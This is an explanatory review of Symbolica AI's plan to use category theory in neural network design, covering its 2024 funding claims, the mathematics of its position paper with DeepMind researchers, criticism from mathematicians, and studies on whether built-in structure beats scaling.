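# Symbolica AI's category-theory approach: reception, criticism and results

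## What Symbolica promised and how it was first received

Symbolica is an artificial intelligence company with offices in San Francisco and London. George Morgan, an engineer who had worked on Tesla's self-driving system, founded it in 2022. It kept a low profile until 9 April 2024, when it announced $33 million of investment and a plan to use category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, to build something better than the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT and its rivals. By 2026 the company was best known for Agentica, software that runs other companies' language models as agents. How much Agentica's results support the original idea depends on what that idea was and how much outsiders knew about it in 2024.

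### Transformers, scaling and category theory

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic steps containing adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are tuned during training to produce good answers. Its architecture is the fixed plan of which steps there are and what feeds into what. The transformer is one such architecture. It turns a text into a row of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each word or piece of a word, and updates each vector with information from the others according to how relevant they are. After many rounds, it gives a probability for every possible next word. No part of the architecture is specific to logic or truth, so whatever a model learns about them comes from training.

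In *Early OpenAI investor bets on alternative Sam Altman’s approach to AI*, an article for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2024) explained that the industry had settled on this design because transformers kept improving beyond the size at which earlier networks stopped. Microsoft and others were therefore spending tens of billions of dollars, betting that larger models would keep performing better. Researchers call this strategy scaling, which means improving models mainly by adding data, parameters and computing power.

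Symbolica began as Morgan's objection to relying on scale. Goldman (2024), in the Fortune interview piece *Vinod Khosla is betting on a former Tesla autopilot engineer who quit*, traced that objection to his four years at Tesla. Morgan thought that Elon Musk and Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, had simply "cranked the scale knob" while full self-driving stayed out of reach. Goldman quotes no reply from either of them. Morgan wanted more design in the architecture, and he compared current practice to alchemy, in which people mix things together, see what happens and try again.

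Category theory is the mathematics of objects, the maps between them and how those maps compose. If f is a map from A to B, and g is a map from B to C, then there is a composite map g∘f from A to C. Grouping makes no difference, so h∘(g∘f) = (h∘g)∘f, and every object has an identity map that changes nothing. Any collection of objects and maps that follows these rules is a category. The objects might be sets, shapes or the data types of a programming language. For example, if the objects are texts, whole numbers and yes-or-no answers, "count the letters" maps texts to numbers, "is it even?" maps numbers to answers, and the composite maps texts to answers. A functor maps one category to another and preserves composition, so F(g∘f) = F(g)∘F(f). This lets mathematicians recognise the same pattern in two unrelated fields.

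This might appeal to someone designing neural networks because a network is a composite of layers, and many rules that a model ought to obey are equations between composites. For example, if r reverses a list, then r∘r is the identity, because reversing a list twice gives back the original. If designers could derive the layers from such equations, the model would obey the rules from the start, without needing thousands of examples to learn them.

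### The claims of 2024

Most of the claims come from interviews that Morgan gave in launch week. Put so that somebody could check them, they come to five.

1. Symbolica would build "an entire class of models that outperform the transformer", as Morgan told Goldman. The natural test sets a Symbolica architecture against a transformer of similar size and training cost on the same tasks. Morgan told Albergotti that the models would be narrower than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and "way better than GPT-4 could ever be at a specific task", so beating it task by task would be enough.
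2. The models would need less data and less computing power. Morgan's reasoning, in an interview with the technology site VentureBeat, was that an architecture "natively capable of reasoning" has less to learn. McKay, in *Symbolica Raises $31M to Redesign AI with Structured Reasoning*, added a claim about speed: trained models would run faster by an order of magnitude. Both are easy to measure, the first by plotting accuracy against the number of training examples.
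3. People would be able to see how the models reach their answers. Morgan called the approach a "one-way ticket to interpretability", and the company's website that spring, which a commenter copied into *Any thoughts on Symbolica?*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, promised a model of the world that is "explainable and verifiable". This claim is the hardest to pin down. A fair test might ask outsiders to inspect a trained model and predict its behaviour on new inputs.
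4. Customers would state their constraints and Symbolica would build an architecture to meet them. "We know it's going to work," Morgan told Albergotti.
5. A coding assistant would come first, in early 2025. Tong, in *Symbolica raises $31 million to develop AI systems to compete with OpenAI*, reported the date for Reuters, along with the reason for the wait: the company still had to hire people and train the model.

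The fourth claim conflates satisfying a constraint with performing a task. Mathematics can guarantee that an architecture satisfies a constraint, such as that reversing a list twice returns the original list. But a network that returns every list unchanged also satisfies that constraint, and it never reverses anything. The guarantee is useful, but someone still has to train the model and measure how well it performs the task.

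Early accounts also differed on what Symbolica would sell. Reuters described it as a developer of foundation models (large general-purpose models) competing with OpenAI. Albergotti wrote that it was not a direct competitor, since its core product would be custom architectures that customers would use to train their own models. Morgan told VentureBeat that the company was "not building a model", though it would turn one into a product. The narrowest statement of purpose came a few weeks later in a recruitment notice, *Category Theory / Type Theory / Machine Learning research posts at Symbolica*. In it, Verity (2024), the company's Director of Symbolics, wrote that the theory would be applied to code synthesis (the automatic writing of programs) and theorem proving. Those are sensible places to start, because a computer can check proofs and test programs, so the results can be judged without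 settling whether the model "reasons".

### What the early judgements rested on

Khosla Ventures led the investment, joined by Day One Ventures, General Catalyst, Abstract Ventures and Buckley Ventures. Reports differ on the size of the Series A, a start-up's first large funding round. Goldman put it at $33 million, and Tong and McKay put it at $31 million. VentureBeat and SiliconANGLE's *Beyond Transformers* (2024) gave $33 million as the total including seed money, the smaller sum that gets a company started. Vinod Khosla had put in $2 million of seed money the year before, so the figures agree if Fortune mistakenly called the total a Series A.

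Khosla, who had invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019, was the most prominent supporter. He admitted to Goldman that he did not understand the mathematical paper Symbolica had written with researchers at Google DeepMind, and added that very few people in the world fully understand category theory. He relied on the people involved, saying that "when these really smart people gravitate to an idea, it's an important idea". This may be perfectly reasonable for a venture capitalist who can afford to lose most of his investments, and Khosla guessed that he had backed 40 to 50 AI companies since 2012. He gave Symbolica a "reasonably good shot", which is much weaker than Morgan's "exceedingly confident". Christopher Kauffman, a partner at General Catalyst, told Tong that the industry was struggling with the cost and reliability of transformers, but that would be true even if Symbolica's alternative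 failed.

Albergotti, the most careful of the journalists, wrote that he had not seen the technology and could not vouch for it. He thought that in ten years methods like Symbolica's might turn out to have been the path to AI that reasons, but he also included the opposing view of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who expected scaled-up transformers to get there. VentureBeat went further and called the approach "increasingly validated by the AI research community". Its only evidence was the paper with the DeepMind researchers, which it said showed that the approach could supersede geometric deep learning, the earlier programme of deriving network layers from the symmetries of the data. McKay's article makes the same point in almost the same words and ends on the same line, so it adds little independent support.

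The paper does not show that the research community had validated Symbolica's approach. It is a position paper that argues for a direction of research, and a reviewer can find the argument sound and interesting without anyone having built a product. Two of its six authors were Symbolica's own research leads, so some of the support came from within the company. The DeepMind researchers signed as individual scientists, as people at large laboratories often do with outside colleagues. This did not commit DeepMind to using the method or endorsing a coding assistant that Symbolica had not yet trained. Several launch stories obscured this distinction by using the phrase "co-authored with Google DeepMind". Semafor had to correct an early version of its article, which had stated that some Symbolica employees used to work at DeepMind.

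The co-authorship makes it unlikely that category theory was only a sales pitch, because capable researchers with other work to do found the mathematics worth their time. The investors may also have seen more than the paper. According to the research leads, who gave no measurements, Symbolica's engineers had made concrete progress on a model that handled text without producing it one word at a time, and this was among the "key signals" that closed the round.

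### From hypergraphs to categories

That statement comes from an exchange on The n-Category Café, a blog that category theorists read. The day after the launch, John Baez, a mathematical physicist who writes regularly for the blog, passed on six job adverts from Symbolica and retold the story from Fortune in *Machine Learning Jobs for Category Theorists* (Baez, 2024). He wrote, "Some category theorists are worried about hype," and said that he worried more about what would happen if the technology worked.

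The research leads, Bruno Gavranović and Paul Lessard, replied the next day to correct the story. They wrote that Symbolica "was not started to improve ML using category theory". The $2 million of seed money had gone towards hypergraph rewriting, a different approach to symbolic reasoning. A hypergraph is a network whose links can each join any number of points. Rewriting repeatedly applies rules that replace one pattern with another wherever it occurs, and Symbolica originally planned to use it to make learning more efficient. The approach was "eventually shown unviable". Around November 2023, about five months before the launch, the company turned to categorical deep learning, which uses category theory to specify neural network architectures. Gavranović had just finished a doctoral thesis on its foundations.

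Fortune reported that Khosla gave Morgan the $2 million to prove the value of category theory for AI. "He delivered that, very credibly," Khosla recalled. This contradicts the research leads' account of what the money was for, and a hiring notice from the time favours their account. *Symbolic Machine Learning Startup Hiring Researchers* (Morgan, July 2023) described an alternative to neural networks "using hypergraph rewriting" and asked for experts in term rewriting, graph rewriting, group theory, graph theory and theorem proving, but not category theory.

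In Fortune's account of the launch, an investor paid for a test of an idea, the idea passed, and more money followed. But the research leads said the company had dropped its first idea and had been working on the second for less than half a year. It is also unclear what Morgan "delivered". Baez, replying to a puzzled reader, took it to be a written plan for using category theory in AI. A good plan can justify funding research, but it doesn't show that the idea works.

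### The category theorists' worries

The worry about hype that Baez mentioned also came up on the Category Theory Zulip, a chat server for researchers in the field. Gavranović had opened a thread there to announce his thesis, and after the launch other members used it to ask about the company. Noah Chrein asked what the $30 million was for, and Gavranović answered that it was for the research programme, staff and computing power. A member called fosco asked how much of it would go to fellow category theorists. Morgan Rogers, who had read Khosla's admission that he did not understand the paper, did not want category theory "beached by a tech hype tide", though he allowed that success might persuade policymakers to fund the subject. Gavranović called this "a justified concern". He wrote that it was easy to overpromise, and that he and others at the company were trying to stay grounded.

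These mathematicians feared that people would blame their subject if a company made promises in its name and failed to keep them. Their fear did not come from doubting the mathematics. One participant thought the structure-first view of AI "probably correct" and for that reason expected more venture capitalists to arrive and start poaching category theorists. More than a year later, in June 2025, a reader of Baez's post asked which concrete machine learning problems categories were solving. Baez replied that he thought category theory was better at solving abstract ones.

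By then Baez had published a gloomier account of Symbolica. *Category Theorists in AI*, his February 2025 survey, presented the company as "a cautionary tale" (Baez, 2025). In his account, Morgan hired category theorists, including Dominic Verity and Neil Ghani, at the suggestion of Gavranović and Lessard, but "was never fully sold on category theory" and still wanted to pursue hypergraphs. As the disagreements continued, Morgan fired some of the category theorists and had one of them removed from his office, and another resigned.

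Baez does not give a source or name those who left. He counts many of the people in his survey as friends, so he is well placed to hear such things but may be inclined to take their side. He writes that nondisclosure agreements keep them from talking publicly, so they can neither confirm the story nor correct it. Members of the Zulip server saw a draft of Baez's *Category theorists in AI* (2025) about twelve hours before publication. Nobody there disputed the part about Symbolica, though they were mostly suggesting other organisations for the list. Nobody replied for Symbolica in the comments under the finished post, and no public reply from the company has surfaced elsewhere. The account seems plausible, but it is second-hand and one-sided. If it is accurate, Morgan never accepted that the hypergraph approach had failed. Nothing in the launch interviews suggested a disagreement about the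 company's central method.

Symbolica next turned to agents. On its 2026 website, *Intelligence, Redefined*, the company still describes itself as a pioneer of applied category theory and writes, in the present tense, of architectures with built-in reasoning. The only product it lists as launched is Agentica, which works "on top of any model", and it does not mention the coding assistant. Symbolica connects Agentica to category theory through types and composition, which it calls two of the theory's "fundamental building blocks". In 2024, Morgan was promising something close to a single architecture that joins symbolic and neural intelligence. The company now calls joining the two in this way the most important outstanding problem in AI research and writes that it will take several fundamental breakthroughs.

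## What the mathematics shows, and what it adds to geometric deep learning

Symbolica's position paper with the Google DeepMind researchers is the fullest public account of the mathematics behind the company's 2024 claims. *Position* (Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML, starts from the two ways engineers describe a neural network. They can list the constraints it should satisfy, or write out the arithmetic it performs, as in programming libraries such as PyTorch. Getting from one description to the other is hard, and the paper proposes using category theory to connect them.

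### Symmetry and the two-pixel layer

Geometric deep learning already provides such a bridge for one kind of constraint, symmetry. A symmetry is a reversible transformation that leaves the essentials alone, such as shifting a picture or renumbering the atoms in a molecule. A set of symmetries forms a group if it contains "do nothing", an inverse for every member, and the result of doing any two in a row. Write g·x for the input x after transformation g. A layer f is equivariant if

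f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every g and x, so that transforming first and applying the layer second gives the same result as the reverse order. If a layer marks the edges in a photograph and somebody moves the photograph three pixels to the left, the marks should move three pixels to the left as well.

The smallest example in the paper is a picture with two pixels, x₁ and x₂. A linear layer multiplies the picture by a matrix with four free weights:

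f(x₁, x₂) = (ax₁ + bx₂, cx₁ + dx₂).

The only symmetry, apart from doing nothing, is swapping the pixels. Swapping before the layer gives (ax₂ + bx₁, cx₂ + dx₁), and swapping after it gives (cx₁ + dx₂, ax₁ + bx₂). The two results agree for every picture only if c = b and d = a. The matrix must therefore be [[a, b], [b, a]], which has two free weights instead of four. Training can set a and b to any values without breaking the symmetry.

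For a row of k pixels whose ends join up, the same calculation leaves k free weights out of k², or a thousand instead of a million when k is 1,000. Each row of the matrix is the row above it shifted one place. This is convolution, which engineers were using in image networks in the 1980s. Such a layer should need less data, mainly because it has fewer weights to learn, provided the problem has the symmetry.

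### From symmetries to lists

Much of computing is not reversible. Petar Veličković, one of the DeepMind authors, gives the example of route finding in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Making deep learning perform real algorithms with Category Theory* (2025), a recorded discussion with several of the paper's authors. Many different road maps have exactly the same shortest distances, so nobody can recover the map from the distances, and no group contains the step from map to distances. Veličković describes the team as relaxing the definition of a group into that of a category in two stages. They first stopped requiring inverses, and then stopped requiring that any two operations can follow each other.

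The position paper first restates equivariance without mentioning groups. It starts with the rule that turns any set X into G × X, the set of pairs (g, x) of a transformation g and an element x of X. This rule is an endofunctor, meaning a functor from a category to itself. It becomes a monad when given two maps, one that pairs x with the "do nothing" transformation and one that merges two successive transformations into one. An algebra for this monad is a set with a way of applying each transformation g to each element x, which gives g·x. A homomorphism is a map f between two algebras that gives the same result whether the transformation is applied before or after f. This is the usual equivariance condition, f(g·x) = g·f(x), so up to this point the paper has only restated it in new vocabulary.

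The generalisation comes from putting something else in place of G × X. For lists with elements from a set A, the paper uses the endofunctor F(X) = 1 + A × X. An item of F(X) is either a single token meaning "nothing here" or a pair consisting of an element of A and an item of X. An algebra for F is then a set X with a starting value r0 and a rule r1 for combining an element with a value. Lists form an algebra themselves: their starting value is the empty list, Nil, and their rule is Cons, which puts an element on the front. A homomorphism f from lists to any other such algebra has to satisfy two equations, in which h is the first element of a list and t is the rest:

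f(Nil) = r0

f(Cons(h, t)) = r1(h, f(t))

The list 3, 5, 2 is Cons(3, Cons(5, Cons(2, Nil))). Using the equation for Cons three times and the one for Nil once gives

f([3, 5, 2]) = r1(3, r1(5, r1(2, r0))).

If r0 is 0 and r1 is addition, the value goes from 0 to 2, then 7, then 10. If r1 instead ignores the element and adds one, the result is 3, the length of the list. Programmers call such a function a fold, and r0 and r1 determine it completely. Like equivariance, the equations require f to respond predictably when the input changes. But the change here is adding an element to the front of the list, which cannot be reversed by adding more elements.

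If the values are vectors and r1 is a small trainable network, called a cell, the formula describes a recurrent neural network, a common design for text before the transformer. The network reads the list from the far end, updating its vector for 2, then 5, then 3. It uses r1 with the same weights at every step, so a longer list needs no new weights. Replacing lists with trees gives recursive networks, and reversing the arrows gives networks that produce an endless stream of outputs.

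The equations determine how the copies of the cell connect, but not what the cell computes. The constraint on the two-pixel layer left only two numbers in the matrix to choose, whereas for lists r1 can be any differentiable function, so engineers still have to find a good one by experiment.

### Weight tying

The paper's most original part is probably its treatment of weight tying, the practice of reusing weights, as the recurrent network does. The paper works in a setting called Para, where a map from A to B is a pair (P, f). Here P is a set of possible weights, and f is a function that takes weights and an input to an output. Connecting (P, f) to (Q, g) gives a map with weights in P × Q, which sends x to g(q, f(p, x)). Three cells in a row therefore have separate weights. Composing with the copying map, which sends p to (p, p, p), gives all three the same weights.

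Para includes such maps between sets of weights, which makes it a 2-category, a structure with objects, maps, and maps between maps. One such map sends (a, b) to (a, b, b, a) and turns the unconstrained two-pixel layer into the symmetric one. Weight tying can also be more complicated than copying. One example in the appendix turns a single number into an infinite stream, using an infinite row of weights determined by two numbers. If those numbers are 2 and ½, the weights are 2, 1, ½, ¼ and so on.

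Gavranović and colleagues prove that when a map with weights forms a suitably relaxed kind of algebra, its weights automatically come with operations for copying and discarding that obey the expected laws. This gives a formal reason for copying and discarding weights, which programmers already do by habit. The researchers conjecture, but do not prove, that cells in general correspond exactly to the full networks they generate, and they work through five kinds of network individually.

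### Derivations and hypotheses

All the architectures that the paper derives already existed, including convolutional, graph, recurrent and recursive networks. Its contribution is to put them in one framework, which geometric deep learning couldn't do because it doesn't cover lists and trees. The paper credits a 2015 blog post by Christopher Olah for the link between networks and such data types. It reports no experiments, even in the appendices, which contain definitions, proofs and worked examples, so it offers no evidence about accuracy, speed or the amount of training data needed.

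The paper's closest statements to Symbolica's sales pitch are hypotheses and hopes at the end. It suggests that networks might learn "verifiably correct logical argument, or code", and that a suitable choice of algebras would restrict a network to well-typed functions. A well-typed program never passes text to a step that expects a number. This restriction would be useful for a coding model but, like the rule about reversing a list twice, it wouldn't guarantee correct output. For example, a function that sorts a list has the same type as one that deletes everything after the first element, because both take a list and return a list. To guarantee a correct sort, somebody would have to express "sorted" as part of the constraint and then find a trainable network that obeys it, but the paper doesn't construct such a network.

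The mathematics also lacks a full account of the transformer. The position paper can describe the symmetry of attention, the step in which a transformer weighs the relevance of its inputs, where reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way. But about ten months after Symbolica's launch, Dudzik, Veličković and colleagues noted in *Tensor Species* (2025), the slides for a talk by Andrew Dudzik, that nobody seemed to know a good "purely algebraic" theory of attention. Dudzik also warned that "simply porting existing ideas won't do", because structures that need few resources in ordinary computing can need impractically many in a neural network. An ordering of ten items takes about 33 bits to store by the formula on the slides, but a vector with one coordinate for each possible ordering needs 3,628,800 numbers.

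Two of the paper's authors have described it in nearly opposite terms. In *Categorical Deep Learning*, a talk given a week after the launch, Gavranović (2024) summed it up as "Less about CT, more about application". In slides, Dudzik called it "a category theory paper disguised as a machine learning position paper", which seems more accurate.

### Does the constraint explain the model?

Symbolica's promise of models that people could interpret depends on how much they can learn about a trained network from its constraints. In the two-pixel layer, setting a = 1 and b = 0 leaves the picture unchanged, while a = 0 and b = 1 swaps the pixels. Setting both to ½ replaces each pixel with the average, and a = 1 and b = −1 measures the difference between them. All four functions satisfy the constraint, so someone who knows only the constraint can't tell which one the layer has learned. With two weights,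 one can work out the function by looking at a and b. Doing the same for a network with a billion weights is the original problem of interpretability, and it remains even if the constraint has halved the number of weights.

Dudzik's slides include the first page of a 2025 paper by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark that shows how large the gap can be. They studied how three language models add whole numbers from 0 to 99. The architectures were fully known but contain no procedure for addition, so the researchers had to reverse-engineer one by intervening on the models' internal activity. They found that the models place numbers on a helix and add by rotating it, rather like moving the hands of a clock. Abbott and Zardini (2026), who use category theory themselves, make the same distinction in *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms*, where they write that "black-box" behaviour emerges from a network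 and can be separated from the study of architectures.

The company's other word, "verifiable", has better support. Anyone can prove, without running the two-pixel layer, that it commutes with swapping for any choice of weights. Such guarantees could matter a great deal. *Learning with Invariant Preferences*, an enthusiastic response from the CyberCat Institute, which works on related mathematics, proposes architectures guaranteed to act on their designers' preferences "no matter what" they learn. The essay also identifies the main difficulty, which is that a system acts on its own model of the world, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that model is. The essay was a pitch for an unfunded project and had no trained network to compare with other systems.

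### A language or new results?

The usual complaint about applied category theory is that it redescribes what people already know. In *Papers Where CT Is Essential For Theoretical Results in AI?*, Pierre R raised a careful version of this complaint on the Category Theory Zulip in October 2025. Pierre R was planning a master's thesis, and a professor of category theory had asked whether category theory was mainly a succinct language for AI or whether some important result in AI needed its theorems.

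Nobody in the thread named such a result. Ryan Wisnesky replied that category theory applies wherever systems compose, just as group theory applies wherever there is symmetry, but that clever people can often manage without either. James Deikun thought there were probably no important results for which category theory was essential. He didn't hold this against it, because he thought hardly any theory applies to the AI that people actually use. Baez had said in June that category theory was better at abstract problems in machine learning than at concrete ones. He now said that it was often useful less for its theorems than for the software built around it, and that the theorems often "merely show that the software makes sense".

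The mathematics can still be useful, because a common language can help people notice that two designs are the same, or that a third is missing. In the Machine Learning Street Talk discussion, it is compared to the periodic table, which turned alchemy into chemistry. That comparison sets a high standard, since Mendeleev's table won people over partly by predicting elements that chemists then found. The equivalent here would be a new architecture that is derived from the theory and beats the standard one. The discussion offers reasons to look for one, such as Veličković's remark that permutation symmetry cuts the data a model needs "almost exponentially", but no experiment that compares a categorical design with an ordinary one. Another participant says he is "hoping" that category theory will extend the methods of geometric deep learning to more general structures.

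Some later academic work goes beyond redescription. Mašulović (2026), in *Coalgebras for categorical deep learning*, proves two new theorems. He replaces algebras with coalgebras, in which the arrow points the other way, so that a group action sends each x to the complete table of its transformed versions. His first theorem shows that structure of this kind on a set of data has a counterpart on the vectors that represent the data. The second shows that a network with one hidden layer can approximate continuous equivariant functions in this wider sense. The proof of the first uses the Kan extension, a standard categorical tool, so category theory contributes to the result itself. A sceptic could reply that the question only arises for someone already thinking in categories. The second theorem shows that good weights exist, but not that training will find them or how many examples it would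 take. Mašulović offers no comparison with a baseline.

*From categorized neural architectures to subexponential proof theory* (2026) goes from a family of architectures to a category, then to a system of logic, and finally proves that the logic is sound for those architectures. This is again a result about the formalism, and the paper does not claim that a model performs better.

The work closest to what Symbolica promised goes in the opposite direction, starting from logic and building a network. Nye (2025), in *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures*, criticises categorical deep learning as "descriptive rather than prescriptive", because it characterises networks that satisfy a constraint without giving a procedure for building them. The criticism is reasonable for logic but a little unfair to the two-pixel example, where solving the constraint produces the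 layer. Nye's procedure turns each logical connective into a smooth function. For instance, "and" becomes σ(β(x + y − 1.5)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and β controls how sharply it does so. With β = 10, "true and true" gives about 0.993 and "true and false" about 0.007.

In the abstract, Nye calls logical violations "mathematically impossible", but the guarantee is approximate for finite β and becomes exact only in the limit. The networks can express only functions that belong to the chosen logic. Within that logic, they should be much easier to interpret than a transformer, since each layer stands for a known connective. Nye does not train any of these networks on data or compare them with a standard model, and leaves the specialised training methods they need to future research.

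Earlier work by some of the same people does include measurements. Dudzik's slides reproduce the abstract of a 2022 paper in which he and Veličković used category theory to relate graph neural networks to dynamic programming, a family of algorithms that solve a large problem by solving smaller ones. They report better-grounded designs for some graph tasks and results on CLRS, a benchmark in which networks learn to imitate textbook algorithms, but they don't give the size of any improvement in the abstract. In another 2022 abstract on the slides, Euan Ong and Veličković describe training networks to combine messages from many neighbours using an operation for which order and grouping make no difference. These networks can combine messages in pairs, so a thousand messages take about ten rounds, compared with a thousand steps for a recurrent network. Their performance was competitive with the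 recurrent version, so the gain over that baseline was in parallelism, not accuracy. The algebra behind it is old and fairly elementary.

Abbott and Zardini's 2026 paper comes with working code and fits Baez's remark about software. It deals with broadcasting, which extends an operation on one row of numbers to a whole table. Ordinary notation often leaves out the direction in which the operation runs, but dividing the work among thousands of processors requires this information. Abbott and Zardini define a category that records the direction, and they provide Python and TypeScript libraries that can draw a model as a diagram or compile it to PyTorch. They use the framework to describe the full architecture of DeepSeek-V3, a large language model from China.

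The hope is to automate the search for faster ways to run a given model. FlashAttention, which computes exactly the same attention function far more efficiently, appeared five years after the transformer. In earlier work, Abbott and Zardini showed how to derive it step by step from diagrams. If the method is widely adopted, it could save a lot of money on running transformers. Making transformers cheaper to run is a different aim from replacing them with an architecture that reasons better, and the paper doesn't set out to compare the accuracy of trained models.

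## Whether built-in structure can compete with scale

The position paper reported no experiments, so in 2024 outsiders had to judge Symbolica partly by how similar ideas had fared. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computation had ended up beating systems built on human knowledge.

### The bitter lesson and its limits

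In computer chess, most researchers tried to build in what strong players know, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton explains this pattern by the fact that computing power keeps getting cheaper. He argues that built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, and researchers have meanwhile neglected search and learning, which keep improving as computation grows.

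Sutton lists symmetries among the things researchers should stop building in, so his argument covers geometric deep learning and Symbolica's extension of it. Yet he also writes approvingly that modern vision networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", and convolution is a built-in symmetry. He therefore accepts some structure, but he gives no rule for deciding how much is too much.

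In the LessWrong thread about Symbolica, one commenter bet against the company having much commercial success. When asked if this was based on knowledge of the company's method, the commenter called it an "outside view", a judgement from the record of similar attempts, and cited the bitter lesson. The commenter also expected trouble for any system that learns only clean abstractions that fit together neatly. Another commenter replied that the lesson doesn't strictly apply, because Symbolica's models would still learn, and learning is one of the two methods Sutton recommends. This commenter thought the company would be "in the clear" as long as its models improved with more computation.

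The reply is right that a constrained network learns its weights, but Sutton's warning about symmetries applies to systems that learn too. Whether the constraint does harm depends largely on whether it is true of the data. If dust dims the right-hand pixel of the two-pixel camera, the best layer would brighten that pixel and leave the other alone, which the symmetric layer can't do however long it trains. A constraint that is exactly true does no such harm, though the data it saves matters less as data becomes plentiful.

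Many everyday categories have unclear boundaries, so the worry about clean abstractions is a good objection to replacing transformers everywhere. It is a much weaker objection to using built-in structure for code and proofs, which obey exact rules. The bitter lesson is also an odd reason to bet against a start-up, because Sutton says that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, and a start-up can make money in that time.

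Physics has some of the clearest cases in favour of built-in structure. In lattice field theory, physicists calculate the behaviour of quantum fields on a grid of points. The writer and physicist Michael Nielsen quotes Kyle Cranmer, a high-energy physicist, as calling some of these problems nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but workable once the network enforces the symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and thought the bitter lesson applied more where domain knowledge is weak.

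Language models aren't a pure example of the bitter lesson either. A Go program can generate its own games, whereas these models learned mostly from text that people wrote. In slides from March 2026, the computational linguist Anna Rogers asked whether a true bitter-lesson solution can exist for language. Rogers argued that artificial examples can teach a model what a summary looks like, but that people have to keep supplying the facts.

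### What transformers learned and what they missed

Gavranović offered more specific evidence for structure on 11 April 2024, in a comment under Baez's post. He focused on how many examples an architecture needs to learn a task. Citing three papers, he wrote that transformers learn symmetries from data but fail at structural recursion, in which a function on a list or tree calls itself on smaller parts. The folds in the position paper work this way.

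One study of symmetry offers little support for Symbolica's approach. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) measured how far hundreds of trained image models departed from exact equivariance when an image was shifted by a tiny amount. Convolutional networks have this symmetry built in and vision transformers don't, yet after training the transformers were often more equivariant. Larger and more accurate models tended to be more equivariant whatever their architecture.

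Part of the reason is that the built-in guarantee is incomplete. A convolution respects shifts by whole pixels, but other standard layers create detail too fine for the pixel grid. When the picture moves by a fraction of a pixel, that detail moves by the wrong amount. Still, engineers often train image models on altered copies of pictures, such as shifted ones. Because they choose the alterations, human knowledge of the symmetry can enter through the data even when the architecture leaves it out.

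To study recursion, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023) trained tiny transformers in *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, with two layers to read the input and two to write the output. One task was to add one to a binary number. The recursive rule is to change a final 0 to 1 and stop, or to change a final 1 to 0 and repeat on the digits before it. So 1011 (eleven) becomes 1100 (twelve).

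The model that wrote the digits in the usual order learned a shortcut. It found where the final run of 1s began, put a 1 just before that point, and filled the rest with 0s. This fails when the number consists entirely of 1s, because the answer then needs an extra digit. The model failed on all such cases in the tests, usually by writing one 0 too few. That error would turn 1111 (fifteen) into 1000 (eight) instead of 10000 (sixteen). Knowing the shortcut, the researchers could predict 91% of the model's failures.

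Zhang and colleagues also had models list the contents of trees. For a tree with "a" at the root, "c" on its left and "t" on its right, listing the root before its branches gives a, c, t, and listing it between them gives c, a, t. The models managed the first kind of list on trees they had never seen but failed completely at the second. The trees were written with the root first, so the first task required only copying the letters without the brackets.

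The third paper tested composition, which overlaps with recursion but isn't the same thing. In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024) trained models with Meta's LLaMA architecture from scratch on four tasks and on the simpler skills each task combines. In one task, the model moves from word to word by matching the last two letters of one to the first two of the next, and outputs the neighbour of each word it reaches. A model with 150 million parameters needed about a million examples to learn this task, roughly ten times as many as all the separate skills together required. Learning those skills alongside the task didn't significantly help.

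By contrast, a simple search procedure with 121 adjustable parameters learned the same task from a single example, once the researchers had supplied the skills as ready-made operations. Symbolica was hoping for this kind of large reduction in data and model size. But the researchers had chosen exactly the right operations in advance, which is seldom possible outside an experiment.

Gavranović's word "fail" is accurate for the second kind of tree list but too strong for the word-matching task, which the transformer did learn, though inefficiently. In a 2023 podcast that Albergotti quoted, Ilya Sutskever thought it more useful to ask what resources a given architecture would need than whether it was "enough", and he allowed that some modification of the transformer might use computing power more efficiently. If he is right, Symbolica's models could need less data and computing power, as the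 company claims, even if transformers can eventually learn everything those models can.

*Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion* (2024) extended the recursion tests to large language models with examples in the prompt, and found that they tended to learn non-recursive rules. Thomm and colleagues also found GPT-4 and Gemini unreliable on their tasks. All of this work predates the models of 2025 and 2026, and much of it used small networks that had to produce the answer directly.

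Zhang and colleagues left large pretrained models and models that write out intermediate steps to future research. Their results suggest why writing out steps might help. A model they trained to carry out one step of a tree traversal did well, but a model with the same setup failed at the whole traversal. A model that can write down the result of each step and read it back doesn't have to do the whole recursion at once.

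### Symbols inside or outside the network

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to match or surpass human intelligence. According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, the vast majority said no, and most thought AI would also need to rely heavily on symbolic methods. This supports neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs. It is only weak support for Symbolica in particular, because a neurosymbolic system can use symbols in several places.

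Symbolica's web page *Neural + Symbolic* describes a "proprietary non-LLM categorical architecture" that can run arbitrary recursive programs as part of the model and generate programs that are "provably correct". In *AI beyond ChatGPT*, Artur d'Avila Garcez (2025) favours a similar approach, in which engineers would write symbolic knowledge into the architecture or into the loss function, the formula that scores a network's mistakes during training. They would then extract rules from the partly trained network, reason about them formally, and put the improved rules back before training further.

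A rule built into the architecture holds for every output, while a penalty in the loss function only discourages violations. Garcez contrasts "provably sound" reasoning with reasoning that merely does well on benchmarks, but a penalty alone can't guarantee soundness. The article is an opinion piece reviewing earlier work, and it doesn't test the full cycle against a current language model.

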